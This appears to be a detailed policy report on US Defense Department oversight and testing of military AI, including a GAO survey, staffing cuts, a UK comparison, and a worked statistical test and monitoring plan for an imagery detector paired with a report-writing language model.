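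Congress had not settled the defence bill either. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain on 17 November, and negotiators were still working on a final text a few days later, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats, who will control both chambers in the next Congress, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

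The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The requirement may have less effect than it appears to have, because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing.

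## The Pentagon's rules and staff for testing AI, 2023 to 2026

Testing the databases, software and reviewers together might have exposed the outdated record at Minab, but it is hard to say which Pentagon office should have done this. Several bodies share responsibility for testing military AI, and some of their documents are only advice. From 2023 to early 2025, the department received or published much guidance on testing AI. In 2025 and 2026, it cut testing staff and told its offices to adopt new models faster.

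### Who tests what

After the developer tests a product, the programme office, which manages the purchase for the government, checks whether the product meets the contract. Each service also has an agency for operational testing, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. These agencies are independent of the programme offices, whose managers have schedules to meet.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the agencies' tests of the most important programmes. The director approves test plans and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office runs few tests itself, but its staff can question gaps in test plans, such as the lack of snowy conditions in a plan for testing a detector.

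According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the Pentagon's AI policy and guidance, while the services and defence agencies carry it out and find the staff to do so. CDAO's Responsible AI Division is named after the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and by streamlining policy barriers. These aims can conflict when the policy barrier is a testing requirement.

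The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is responsible for Maven's detectors, and in 2024 it started a pilot to accredit imagery models. NGA is therefore judging some models that it also supplies to the rest of the armed forces. Accreditation does not cover the databases and reviewers around a model, so an accredited detector can still be used in a faulty process.

Reorganisation has made responsibilities harder to follow. CDAO replaced an earlier AI centre in 2022 and reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The same under secretary oversees the office that wrote the 2025 testing guidebook. Sharing a superior may help AI developers and developmental testers cooperate, but that superior has an interest in quick results. By October 2026 a "Super Intelligence Office" was supporting the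 Maven Smart System, according to Soldier Systems (2026). This office is probably CDAO under a new name.

In 2023, a National Academies study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. To make leadership clearer, it recommended that one senior official champion the subject. It also called for red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The study advised only the Air Force, but Representative Don Bacon made a similar complaint about the whole department at a congressional hearing in May 2025. He said the Pentagon had plenty of leaders but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

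### Binding rules and advice

The documents that govern AI testing differ in force:

| Document | Force | What it does for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law on operational testing | Binding, and only Congress can change it | Requires an operational test of major weapons before full production |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding within the department | Requires independent test data and a monitoring plan, but excludes generative AI |
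| Responsible AI memo (2021) | A statement of what leaders expect | Sets six broad principles, or tenets |
| Responsible AI Pathway (2022) | A plan with tasks for particular offices | Lists 64 lines of work, including tools and guidance |
| Developmental testing guidebook (2025) | Advice | Suggests methods for government testers |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Orders from the Secretary | Sets deadlines for adopting AI |

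The law requires a major weapon to be tested, but the Secretary can go ahead with production even after a bad report. Congress will also have read that report. Much AI software never reaches this test, because it costs too little to count as a major weapon or because a unit adds it to a system already in the field.

In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said the department had signalled that it wanted the 2021 memo followed, but that the memo was "not a department instruction". A programme manager could therefore skip one of its tenets without breaking a rule.

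The department's inspector general, DoD OIG, had already told CDAO to decide which existing guidance to keep or drop, and then approve a department-wide AI policy. The department replied that it was revising its guidance. The 2026 strategy then required CDAO to align existing AI policy with the strategy's directives, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). CDAO therefore has to simplify and speed up its policy at the same time.

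Of the two main testing documents, the binding manual excludes language models, and the advisory guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions. CDAO staff worked on a generative AI toolkit, but it is also advisory. When GenAI.mil opened to Pentagon staff in December 2025, neither the manual nor the guidebook gave testers a way to measure the facts that a summary leaves out.

### What the 2025 guidebook recommends

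The Department of Defense guidebook starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because a model's outputs are unpredictable in practice and can change after a small change in the input. The model also has very many parameters, depends in complicated ways on its training data, and may be too opaque for anyone to understand, and developers change it often. As a result, testers cannot safely generalise from the cases they tried to others.

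If a picture has 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2<sup>400</sup> possible pictures, a number with 121 digits. No laboratory could test an AI on all of them, and a real satellite image has millions of pixels in many shades. Testers can skip most of the possible pictures, which are meaningless noise, but they need a way to choose the few thousand that matter.

The guidebook uses "procedural AI" for older software that follows rules written by people, and says standard software tests are adequate for it. The Patriot's computer would fall into this group. Its history suggests that whether those tests are adequate depends on who chooses the test conditions, since its clock, which failed after 100 hours, would have passed a standard test of a few hours.

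One of the guidebook's main recommendations is to involve testers before the requirements are fixed. Testers can then help replace a requirement that is impossible to test, such as "The system shall recognise vehicles accurately", with one that is testable, such as "The detector shall find at least 80% of tanks in snow, in images with 30-centimetre pixels, with no more than two false alarms per square kilometre". A developer who reads the second version will also know to collect pictures of snow. Testers who are involved early can also influence how a unit plans to use the tool, for example by proposing that analysts search cloudy images themselves if recall under cloud is poor.

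The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. Suppose a detector gives a launcher a score of 0.80 and displays anything above 0.60. A proof might show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% cannot lower the score below 0.60. It would cover every image within that range, which individual tests could not do. But snow changes pixels by far more than 2%, so the proof would not have prevented the winter failure. Such proofs also become harder as models grow.

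Finally, the guidebook describes developmental testing as a continuum that extends past fielding, rather than a single event before it. This suits software that developers retrain every few weeks, but it requires a permanent staff of testers, which became harder to find in the months after publication.

### Fewer overseers and a 30-day target

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office. Some of that work may well have been redundant, since the services' agencies conduct the tests and DOT&E checks their plans.

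The effect of the cut is hard to see from outside. With half the staff, an office can oversee half as many programmes, or the same number for half as long each. In the second case, it still approves every plan and publishes every report, but staff have less time to notice, for example, that all the test images came from one desert. Someone could look for this effect by comparing how many conditions test plans included, and how often DOT&E sent plans back, before and after May 2025.

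Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then set a target of deploying models in the department within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. According to GAO, the strategy called for metrics of AI's effect on the mission, which could help testers if the metrics include missed targets as well as speed. GAO also noted that "responsible AI" now meant using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Those restrictions are separate from accuracy, so a model without them may still summarise badly.

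Thirty days can be enough for a useful test if testers prepare it beforehand. Suppose they already have 100 sets of reports with known answers, and a new model writes a brief of 40 claims from each. At 80 minutes a brief, checking them all takes about 133 hours, or just over four working days for four people. Writing the 100 sets, agreeing on the answers and getting security clearance for the material would take much longer. An office that starts preparing on the day of a model's release will probably miss the deadline or skip the test.

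New models also arrive faster than one team could test them if each test takes 30 days. If eight companies each release a model every three months, the department receives 32 a year, or one about every 11 days. On average, between two and three models would be in testing at any time. A shared test system would save each service from building its own.

In March 2026, the Pentagon sought an evaluation system and a set of benchmarks under the name Mystic Depot. It is unclear what came of the project. Shared benchmarks would let the Pentagon compare suppliers on the same military tasks, which public benchmarks such as *HalluLens* cannot do. However, the questions would need careful protection. If the same 500 questions decided every purchase, suppliers would have a strong incentive to learn them, and a leaked question would soon test memory instead of skill. Testers could replace a fifth of the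 questions after each round and check whether models do worse on the new ones.

The board's power to waive rules is harder to assess. The board cannot waive the law on major weapons, but in principle it could waive the requirement for a monitoring plan in Manual 5000.101, which is not itself a statute. Many waivers may be harmless, such as letting the Navy accept security paperwork that the Army has already completed. But waiving monitoring would remove the evidence needed to decide later whether the waiver was a mistake.

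### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report is one of the few to describe individual projects. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, such as services and agencies, and asked each about one selected use of AI. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and the project descriptions were current through March 2026.

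| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Has the component taken at least one step on governance? | 10 yes |

Czyz told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why the three officials did not know about monitoring. An official still building a prototype may not know who will run it in five years. But not knowing is worrying when a project is close to deployment, because monitoring needs preparation. Developers have to record each output with the model version and the original input. If they start a year after fielding, they cannot recover the first year's errors.

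The seven positive answers offer limited reassurance, because "continuous monitoring" can describe very different activities. A team is monitoring outputs continuously if it tracks whether the software is running, how many people use it and how many objects it flags. In the winter example, such a team would see the number of flags fall but would not learn about the missed launchers, because it checks no unflagged images. It would be more useful for the survey to ask how many outputs each team checks per month, and against what evidence.

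A "no" about risk is also ambiguous, because the four offices that identified no risks may have safe systems or may not have looked. Given how detectors behave in snow and how language models handle long sets of reports, an office that has found no operational risk has probably not looked hard. The six offices that had found some may be in a better position.

The answers about requirements matter most for developmental testing, because if the specification doesn't require reliability or monitoring, a product can pass every check without having either.

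Ten cases are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials told GAO the real total was probably higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of uses, or roughly 25 to 247 of the 378. The survey also took place before the January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show whether faster deadlines have changed the answers.

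### Unfilled posts and unfinished work

GAO found that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. If three people divided the 378 known projects between them, each would have 126 and, working 220 days a year, could spend less than two days on each project. A full staff of ten could spend almost six. The division advises on projects that other offices test, but three people will struggle even to answer questions from hundreds of teams.

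CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring, Military Times reported. By April 2026, four years after the department published the Pathway, officials had also left 29 of its 64 lines of work unfinished. The count is not weighted by importance, so it doesn't show whether the 29 include the most important tasks.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department discuss common problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased. Six of the ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would help them.

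Different offices often buy similar tools, so failing to share test results is wasteful. If the Army discovers that a detector fails under thin cloud, the Navy can add cloudy images to its own test with little effort, but only if it hears about the result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, had already urged federal agencies to collect lessons from AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

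The October report recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out members' duties and how often they meet, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The charter should also help with uneven interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October. That was eight days after publication, which is too soon to conclude much.

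GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that required AI skills. Without that information, it cannot work out how many qualified testers it has. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on this problem and on the division of responsibilities for AI.

### Britain's JSP 936

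Britain has made more of its general AI policy binding than the United States has. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, appeared in November 2024. The first part of a JSP contains directions that staff must follow, and the second contains guidance. The first part of JSP 936 covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, so a British project manager has less freedom to treat responsible AI as a suggestion than an American one following the 2021 memo.

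Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that part applies the policy. The officers jointly described their work in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). GAO's reviewers, who complained about undefined responsibilities, would probably welcome a similar arrangement.

The comparison favours the United States in some respects. American testers have a binding manual devoted to operational tests of AI, with detailed rules on keeping test data from developers. GAO's survey also comes from outside the Pentagon, while the British officers were reporting on work they were responsible for. To learn which country's testers find more errors, researchers would need to give both teams the same faulty detector and count the weaknesses each team reported.

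### The case for speed

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier for national security than "imperfect alignment", and called it unacceptable that staffing and committees worked in cycles of months and years. A former NGA director for analysis argued in a 2026 paper that computer vision is mature and that institutions are slow to adopt it. On this view, more testing of the models would delay a useful tool without changing the old working habits that are the real obstacle.

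There are good reasons for this. Analysts keep missing things while they wait for a tool, and their misses are as hard to notice as the detector's. A supplier may also replace a model before the results of a long test arrive.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the test is to find a serious fault. Suppose a detector would help a unit find 20 more launchers a month, so three months of testing cost 60 launchers. Suppose also that a hidden fault, if there is one, would halve the benefit for two years before anyone noticed. That would cost 10 × 24, or 240 launchers. A test that is certain to reveal the fault pays for itself if the chance of such a fault is greater than

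60 / 240 = 25%

With a one-month test, the figure falls to about 8%. A detector moved from the desert to a snowy region probably exceeds both thresholds, but a small update to a model that already works there may exceed neither. The calculation leaves out strikes on the wrong building, which would justify more testing. It also leaves out the chance that a test misses the fault, which would reduce the amount of testing justified.

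The calculations also suggest that Hegseth and the testers could agree on more than they do. Shorter tests are worth running in more cases, and preparing data and staff in advance makes tests shorter. The empty posts make that preparation harder. The missing council meetings did too, because the four components' difficulties came from too little contact with colleagues, not from a slow committee.

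GAO and others reply that careful testing speeds adoption, because people will use tools they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. Maven's history offers some support for this view. Analysts in Somalia soon abandoned detectors that marked too many objects, and a test with real users would have revealed the problem before deployment.

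GenAI.mil is evidence against the claim that untested tools lose their users. It gained more than a million users within about two months, although no accuracy results for its summaries appear to be public. People apparently adopt a convenient tool without waiting for proof that it is reliable, at least for office work, where mistakes do little harm and are usually easy to correct. The claim therefore holds mainly for visible errors. Users will soon stop using a detector that labels a cloud as a bus, but they may go on for years using one that misses launchers, because they don't notice the misses.

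High usage is therefore a poor substitute for testing, and user trust is a poor measure of success. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system, as the Army had trained them to do. Daniels wants service members to understand a system's limits well enough to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to it, which is possible only if someone has measured those limits.

In a letter of 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that the Pentagon had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Experimentation can be careful if units compare how analysts perform with and without a new model before the department expands access. These comparisons take little time and produce the evidence that both sides of the dispute lack.

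## A test plan for an imagery detector and a report-writing model

A unit can experiment carefully with a new model if it decides beforehand what to measure and which results would make it stop. Suppose a unit receives 10,000 images a week, and 100 of them contain one missile launcher each. A detector flags 150 images a week at first, analysts check the flags, and an LLM turns the confirmed findings into a daily brief. As in the earlier example, the detector's recall starts at 75% and drops to 40% in winter, while its precision stays at 50%.

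A plan for this unit has eight steps. Staff define the use and the tolerable error, hold back independent test data, test the detector and the report-writing model separately, test them together, run the system alongside analysts with its output hidden, field it in stages, monitor it, and set the conditions for withdrawing it. They should write these conditions down before fielding, because a commander who depends on the brief will be reluctant to give it up.

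### The use and the tolerable error

The unit first describes the brief's purpose, which is to help analysts choose which sites to photograph again. The brief does not support strikes, and an area it omits may still contain launchers.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest comparing the designer's intention with how people may use, misuse, abuse or disuse an output. A commander who treats a brief that mentions no launchers as proof that a road is safe is misusing it. Analysts who stop reading the briefs after too many false alarms are an example of disuse. Testers can prepare for both if they anticipate them.

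The unit then sets a limit for each kind of error:

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| A visible launcher does not reach the brief | 40% of launchers, in every approved condition |
| The brief reports a launcher that does not exist | 10% of reported launchers |
| The LLM omits or alters a confirmed finding | 1% of findings |
| The brief calls an area clear although no usable image covered it | Never |

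A limit of 40% is less lax than it may seem. If aircraft photograph each site three times before a launcher moves, and the misses are independent, only 6.4% of launchers escape all three times (0.4<sup>3</sup>). In practice more will escape, because a net that hides a launcher on Monday will probably hide it on Wednesday too.

The limit applies to the whole chain, not just the detector. If the detector finds 75% of launchers, analysts confirm 95% of its correct flags and the LLM keeps 99% of confirmed findings, the share that reaches the brief is

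0.75 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 71%

Lawyers face the same problem when searching large document collections for evidence. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, give the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, followed by software with 80% and human reviewers with 75%. Together, the three stages find only 42% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack criticise vendors who count only the software's recall.

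### Independent test data

A team outside the developer's control should collect the test images and keep them, as the Pentagon's manual requires. The team also has to count independent cases, which may be far fewer than the number of images. If testers photograph 30 launchers ten times each, they have 300 images, but a detector that misses a launcher once will often miss it again. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

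n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number of images per launcher, and ρ measures how similar the results for one launcher are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ρ at 0.5, the 300 images are worth about 55 independent ones.

Testers should also limit how many times developers can submit models. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who submits 20 such models has a 64% chance that at least one passes, if the results are independent. The team can avoid this by sealing part of the data and using it only once, for the final decision on a model.

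### Sample sizes for testing the parts

Testers test the detector separately under each condition, check the LLM's summaries against their sources, and scan both models for trojans. They need to know how many trials each test requires.

If the true rate of an error is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

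p ≈ 3 / n

In each trial, testers give the LLM a set of confirmed findings and check the brief it writes for one particular launcher. If the LLM makes no errors in 300 trials, that supports an error rate below about 1%, which is the limit for the LLM.

The result applies only to the conditions in the trials. The LLM may do well on quiet days but leave out findings on busy ones, or confuse place names from one region. Two workloads, two report formats and three regions make 12 conditions, so testers need about 3,600 trials to support the same limit on the error rate in each. If they divide 300 trials among the 12 conditions and see no errors, the rate in any one condition could still be as high as about 11%.

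A model that is only slightly better than the limit will usually fail such a test. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Testers can allow one error if they run about 470 trials, or two if they run about 630. They must choose the number of trials and allowed errors beforehand, because a team that keeps adding trials until the model passes will approve too many bad models.

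This rule does not suit the detector, which everyone expects to miss a quarter of the launchers. To measure a recall of about 75% to within five percentage points, testers need

1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 288

independent launchers for every condition that the unit wants to approve.

### Too few real examples

No army is likely to have pictures of 288 different enemy launchers in snow. Seif and colleagues also describe a shortage of test data, especially early in development, as a significant limitation. If testers have pictures of only 20 launchers and the detector finds 15, its true recall could be anywhere from about 51%, a clear failure, to about 91%, an excellent result.

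Photographs of captured or borrowed launchers are again the best remedy, followed by synthetic images. DeepTest, a method reviewed by Seif and colleagues, makes new test cases by changing the brightness, contrast, position, scale or rotation of existing images. But testing on 10,000 synthetic images measures recall only on synthetic images, and does not narrow the 51% to 91% range for recall on real ones.

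Testers can check how realistic the synthetic images are by making a synthetic copy of each of 50 real snow scenes and running the detector on both sets. If the detector finds 35 launchers in the copies but only 20 in the real scenes, the copies are too easy. Matching results would show only that the copies are about as hard as the real images for the kinds of scene among the 50. If none of those scenes contains a white camouflage net, testers still do not know whether the software draws nets realistically.

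Synthetic images are more useful for choosing which real-world conditions to test. Seif and colleagues propose combining evidence from tests with different degrees of realism. For example, testers could run the detector on synthetic images covering thousands of combinations of snow depth and sun angle, then use their few days on a real range to photograph the combinations where it did worst.

If real examples remain too few, the unit should leave that condition unapproved and have analysts search those images themselves.

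### Testing the whole system

To test the whole system, testers feed it an image containing a known launcher and check whether the launcher appears in the brief. They use a separate copy of the system, as in the exercise with outdated records. Analysts check the detector's flags at their normal pace, including on night shifts.

This test can reveal faults between parts that work well separately. For example, if two overlapping images show the same launcher, the LLM may report two launchers. The LLM may also rewrite a latitude of 48.30 degrees from the detector as 48 degrees 30 minutes, which is about 22 kilometres away. If a camera feed stops, the detector has nothing to flag, and the LLM may write that there are no launchers in the area. Testers should cut the feed and check that the LLM notes the missing images in its brief. They should also plant outdated records in any database that the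 LLM consults.

With 288 launchers, the margin of error is again about five points, so a result of 71% would clearly meet the requirement that at least 60% reach the brief. If the unit had required 70%, the same result would not have shown whether the requirement was met, because the true rate could be above or below 70%.

### A hidden trial beside analysts

In a hidden trial, the detector and the LLM process live images, but only the testing team sees their output. Analysts search the same images in their usual way. Errors in the new system cannot yet mislead anyone, and the testing team can compare its output with the analysts' work.

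Suppose the detector finds 75 launchers in a week, the analysts find 80, and 60 are on both lists. The method for estimating overlooked translation errors, applied to these two lists, gives 100 launchers in total and a recall of 75% for the detector:

75 × 80 / 60 = 100

The two lists contain 95 different launchers, so about five escaped both. Chance alone could move the estimated total up to about 106.

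Biologists use the same method to count animals from aircraft, with two observers in place of two lists. *Errors in aerial survey count data* reports that, in one set of surveys, each observer missed about 36% of what the other recorded on the same side of the aircraft. *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals* found that observers miss even elephants.

The estimate of 100 is too low if some launchers are invisible to both the detector and the analysts. Biologists distinguish animals that an observer could have seen from animals that were underground or underwater (*An easily implemented single‐visit survey method* gives several examples). If another 40 launchers are parked in garages, the two lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is 140 and the detector has found 54% of them.

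The estimate can also be too low when every launcher is visible, because some are harder to find than others. In this example, the detector and the analysts work independently:

| | Launchers | Detector finds | Analysts find | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 70 | 63 | 63 | 56.7 |
| Partly covered | 60 | 12 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Total | 130 | 75 | 80 | 60.1 |

The totals are almost the same as before, so the formula again gives about 100, although there are 130 launchers. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns against assuming that all objects are equally easy to find. The error is not always large. In a helicopter survey of Arctic waterfowl, allowing for the birds' distance barely changed the estimates (*Effects of distance on detectability of Arctic waterfowl*).

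Testers can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group. In the table, that gives 70 launchers in the open and 60 partly covered, or 130 altogether. But the estimate for partly covered launchers depends on the three or four that appear on both lists. It would be 68 with three and 51 with four. Several weeks of data would make it steadier. No grouping will reveal the launchers in garages, because none of them is on either list.

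Testers should not treat the analysts' list as ground truth. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people miss more targets when targets are rare, for instance when 2% of images contain one instead of 50%. Here only 1% of images contain a launcher. Experts also disagree with each other. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reviewed a whole document collection and a second judged the result, recall and precision would each be about 65%.

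The hidden trial also needs to cover the seasons in which the unit will use the system. A trial that ended in September would have measured 75% recall, and the detector would have passed shortly before it began to miss most launchers.

### Fielding in stages

After the hidden trial, one unit uses the system in the conditions where it passed. Analysts finish searching each image before they see the software's detections, so the unit can keep comparing two independent lists.

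Analysts at a few more units then see the detections immediately, except on a random tenth of the images, which they search without help. Their results on those images show whether they are losing the skill or the habit of searching. The images will contain only about ten launchers a week at each unit, so one unit needs about ten weeks to collect 100. If analysts found 80% of launchers without help during the hidden trial but now find 60%, the unit should give them more practice before relying further on the tool.

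If the results hold up, the army can extend the system to all units, but only in the approved conditions. A unit that moves from farmland to mountains goes back to a hidden trial.

### Audits of rejected images

Once the system is in use, the most direct way to find misses is to check a random sample of the images the detector rejected. Before winter, it rejects 9,850 images a week, 25 of which contain launchers, so a random sample of 1,000 will include about 2.5 misses on average. In winter, 60 of 9,920 rejected images contain launchers, so a sample of the same size will include about six.

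That is a weak signal, because a normal week can also produce six misses by chance. If the unit raises an alarm at six or more misses, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of normal weeks and detect the winter failure in only about 57% of winter weeks.

An audit also gives a very rough estimate of recall. In ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, an article for specialists in electronic legal evidence, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 rejected ones. At 95% confidence, between 0.06% and 0.81% of the rejected documents are relevant, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. That range is narrow enough for the lawyers because their software has found about 4,000 relevant documents. If the launcher unit finds three misses in a sample of 1,000 rejected images, its 9,850 rejected images could contain between 6 and 86 launchers. Because only 75 launchers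 have been found, recall could be between 47% and 93%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, likewise warns that sampling errors are most serious when the rejected pile is large and relevant items are rare.

Auditors should check a sample of accepted images too, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends for documents. If ten of the 75 confirmed launchers are really fuel trucks, an audit of rejected images alone will overstate recall.

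As *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) suggests, auditors can open images until they have found a fixed number of misses, instead of opening a fixed number of images. To find ten misses, they would open about 3,900 images before winter and about 1,650 in winter. Stopping at fewer misses is quicker but gives a less reliable result.

Auditors can also concentrate on images the detector nearly flagged. Suppose the 1,000 rejected images with the highest scores contain 45 of the 60 winter misses. Auditors open 500 of them and 500 of the other 8,920, and find about 22 misses in the high-scoring group and one in the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, they count each miss in the high-scoring group twice and each miss in the rest about 18 times. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 23 launchers to 17 for the same amount of work.

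Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a more elaborate version on six datasets. For a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, their method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling, so 100 checks were as informative as about 900 random ones. In some other tests, it was only about 1.5 times as efficient. They warn that the method may not help when the scores poorly predict where the errors are, as would happen if a detector gave launchers under a new net a score near zero.

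### Seeded items

The unit can also add 50 images with known launchers to the week's work. The detector should find about 37 of them before winter and about 20 in winter. An alarm at 30 or fewer separates the two cases well:

| Check | Average before winter | Average in winter | False alarms in normal weeks | Alarms in winter weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 1,000 rejected images, alarm at 6 misses or more | 2.5 misses | 6 misses | 4% | 57% |
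| Add 50 seeded launchers, alarm at 30 finds or fewer | 37 finds | 20 finds | 1% | Over 99% |

Seeded images are so much more efficient because every one contains a launcher, but they work only if they resemble the images the unit is receiving now. If all 50 date from last summer, the detector will still find about 37 of them in winter, even if it has become worse at finding launchers in current images. The unit therefore needs to photograph its own or borrowed launchers every few weeks, using the same cameras and in current weather. It also has to remove the seeded launchers before the findings reach the brief, and check that all 50 are gone.

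Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software projects an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners.

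Screeners who noticed more projected items also tended to find more of the real ones, so the method measures a relevant skill. But they found projected items more often than real ones. A unit should therefore use seeded images to compare its detection rate from week to week, and not assume that finding 75% of them means finding 75% of enemy launchers.

The airport data also indicate how many seeded items are needed to test individuals. Early in the study, about 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, 189 were needed because most screeners were finding nearly all the items. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. If a unit spreads 50 seeded images a week among ten analysts, each will need 20 weeks to see 100.

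Some seeded items look artificial. Buser and colleagues report that screeners in an earlier study, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. A launcher pasted into a satellite image may have overly sharp edges, and a detector could respond to those edges instead of the launcher.

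A seeding programme can also stop without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that officials at some American airports switched off projection on new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent no projection results to headquarters, which had no process for checking whether all the results had arrived. The launcher unit should treat a week without seeded results as a failed test.

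### Drift, updates and error reports

Drift monitoring compares current images and outputs with those from the approved test period. It does not need ground truth, so software can do it for every image. Useful measures include image brightness, the spread of the detector's scores, the number of flags and the length of the brief. If the detector normally raises 150 flags a week, chance would usually move that number by about 12 either way, so a drop to 80 should prompt an audit. The drop could mean that the detector has become worse or that the enemy has left, and drift monitoring cannot show which.

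Steady accuracy can also hide changes in a model's outputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the variety of their outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. For the daily brief, the equivalent would be an LLM that describes every site in almost the same words. Drift monitoring is also poor at detecting small changes, such as a new camouflage net, which may alter a few hundred pixels in an image of many millions.

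After each change to a model or its settings, the regression test should list every result that differs, not just the overall score. *STRAL (2026)* shows why in tests of software that screens computer-security alerts. In one test, a series of updates gained 3,000 correct detections but lost 2,328 that the original version had made. In another, a stricter policy accepted only one of 511 proposed updates. That update gained 1,935 detections and lost none, but the policy needed 25,550 labelled alerts, compared with 2,000 for the ordinary policy.

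The unit could compromise by listing a few hundred launchers that every new version must find and allowing small losses elsewhere. To compare versions on the rest, testers should run both on the same images. Suppose the old version gets 30% of snow images right and the new one 38%. If each version processes different images, testers need about 550 images per version for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. If both process the same images, about 170 could be enough, provided that only the new version is right on 11% of them and only the old version is right on 3%. Testers should replace some of the test cases regularly, or developers will gradually fit the models to them.

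Users need an easy way to report errors, such as a button that saves the image, the output and both model versions. Someone must then correct the record and tell the user what happened, or people will stop reporting. Most reports will concern false alarms, so the unit should investigate every report of a miss, such as one from a drone pilot who finds a launcher at a site the detector had rejected.

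Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review revealed them. The sample is small. The true share is probably higher, because the sample cannot include errors that nobody has discovered.

The unit can also monitor its analysts. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in the recommendations that operators accept. If an analyst who used to reject half of the flags now accepts nearly all of them, the detector may have improved or the analyst may have stopped checking. Seeding a few false alarms would show whether the analyst is still checking.

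### Conditions for withdrawal

The unit sets its triggers and the response to each one in advance:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The detector finds 30 or fewer of 50 seeded launchers | Analysts search all images in the affected condition |
| A week passes without seeded results | The same response |
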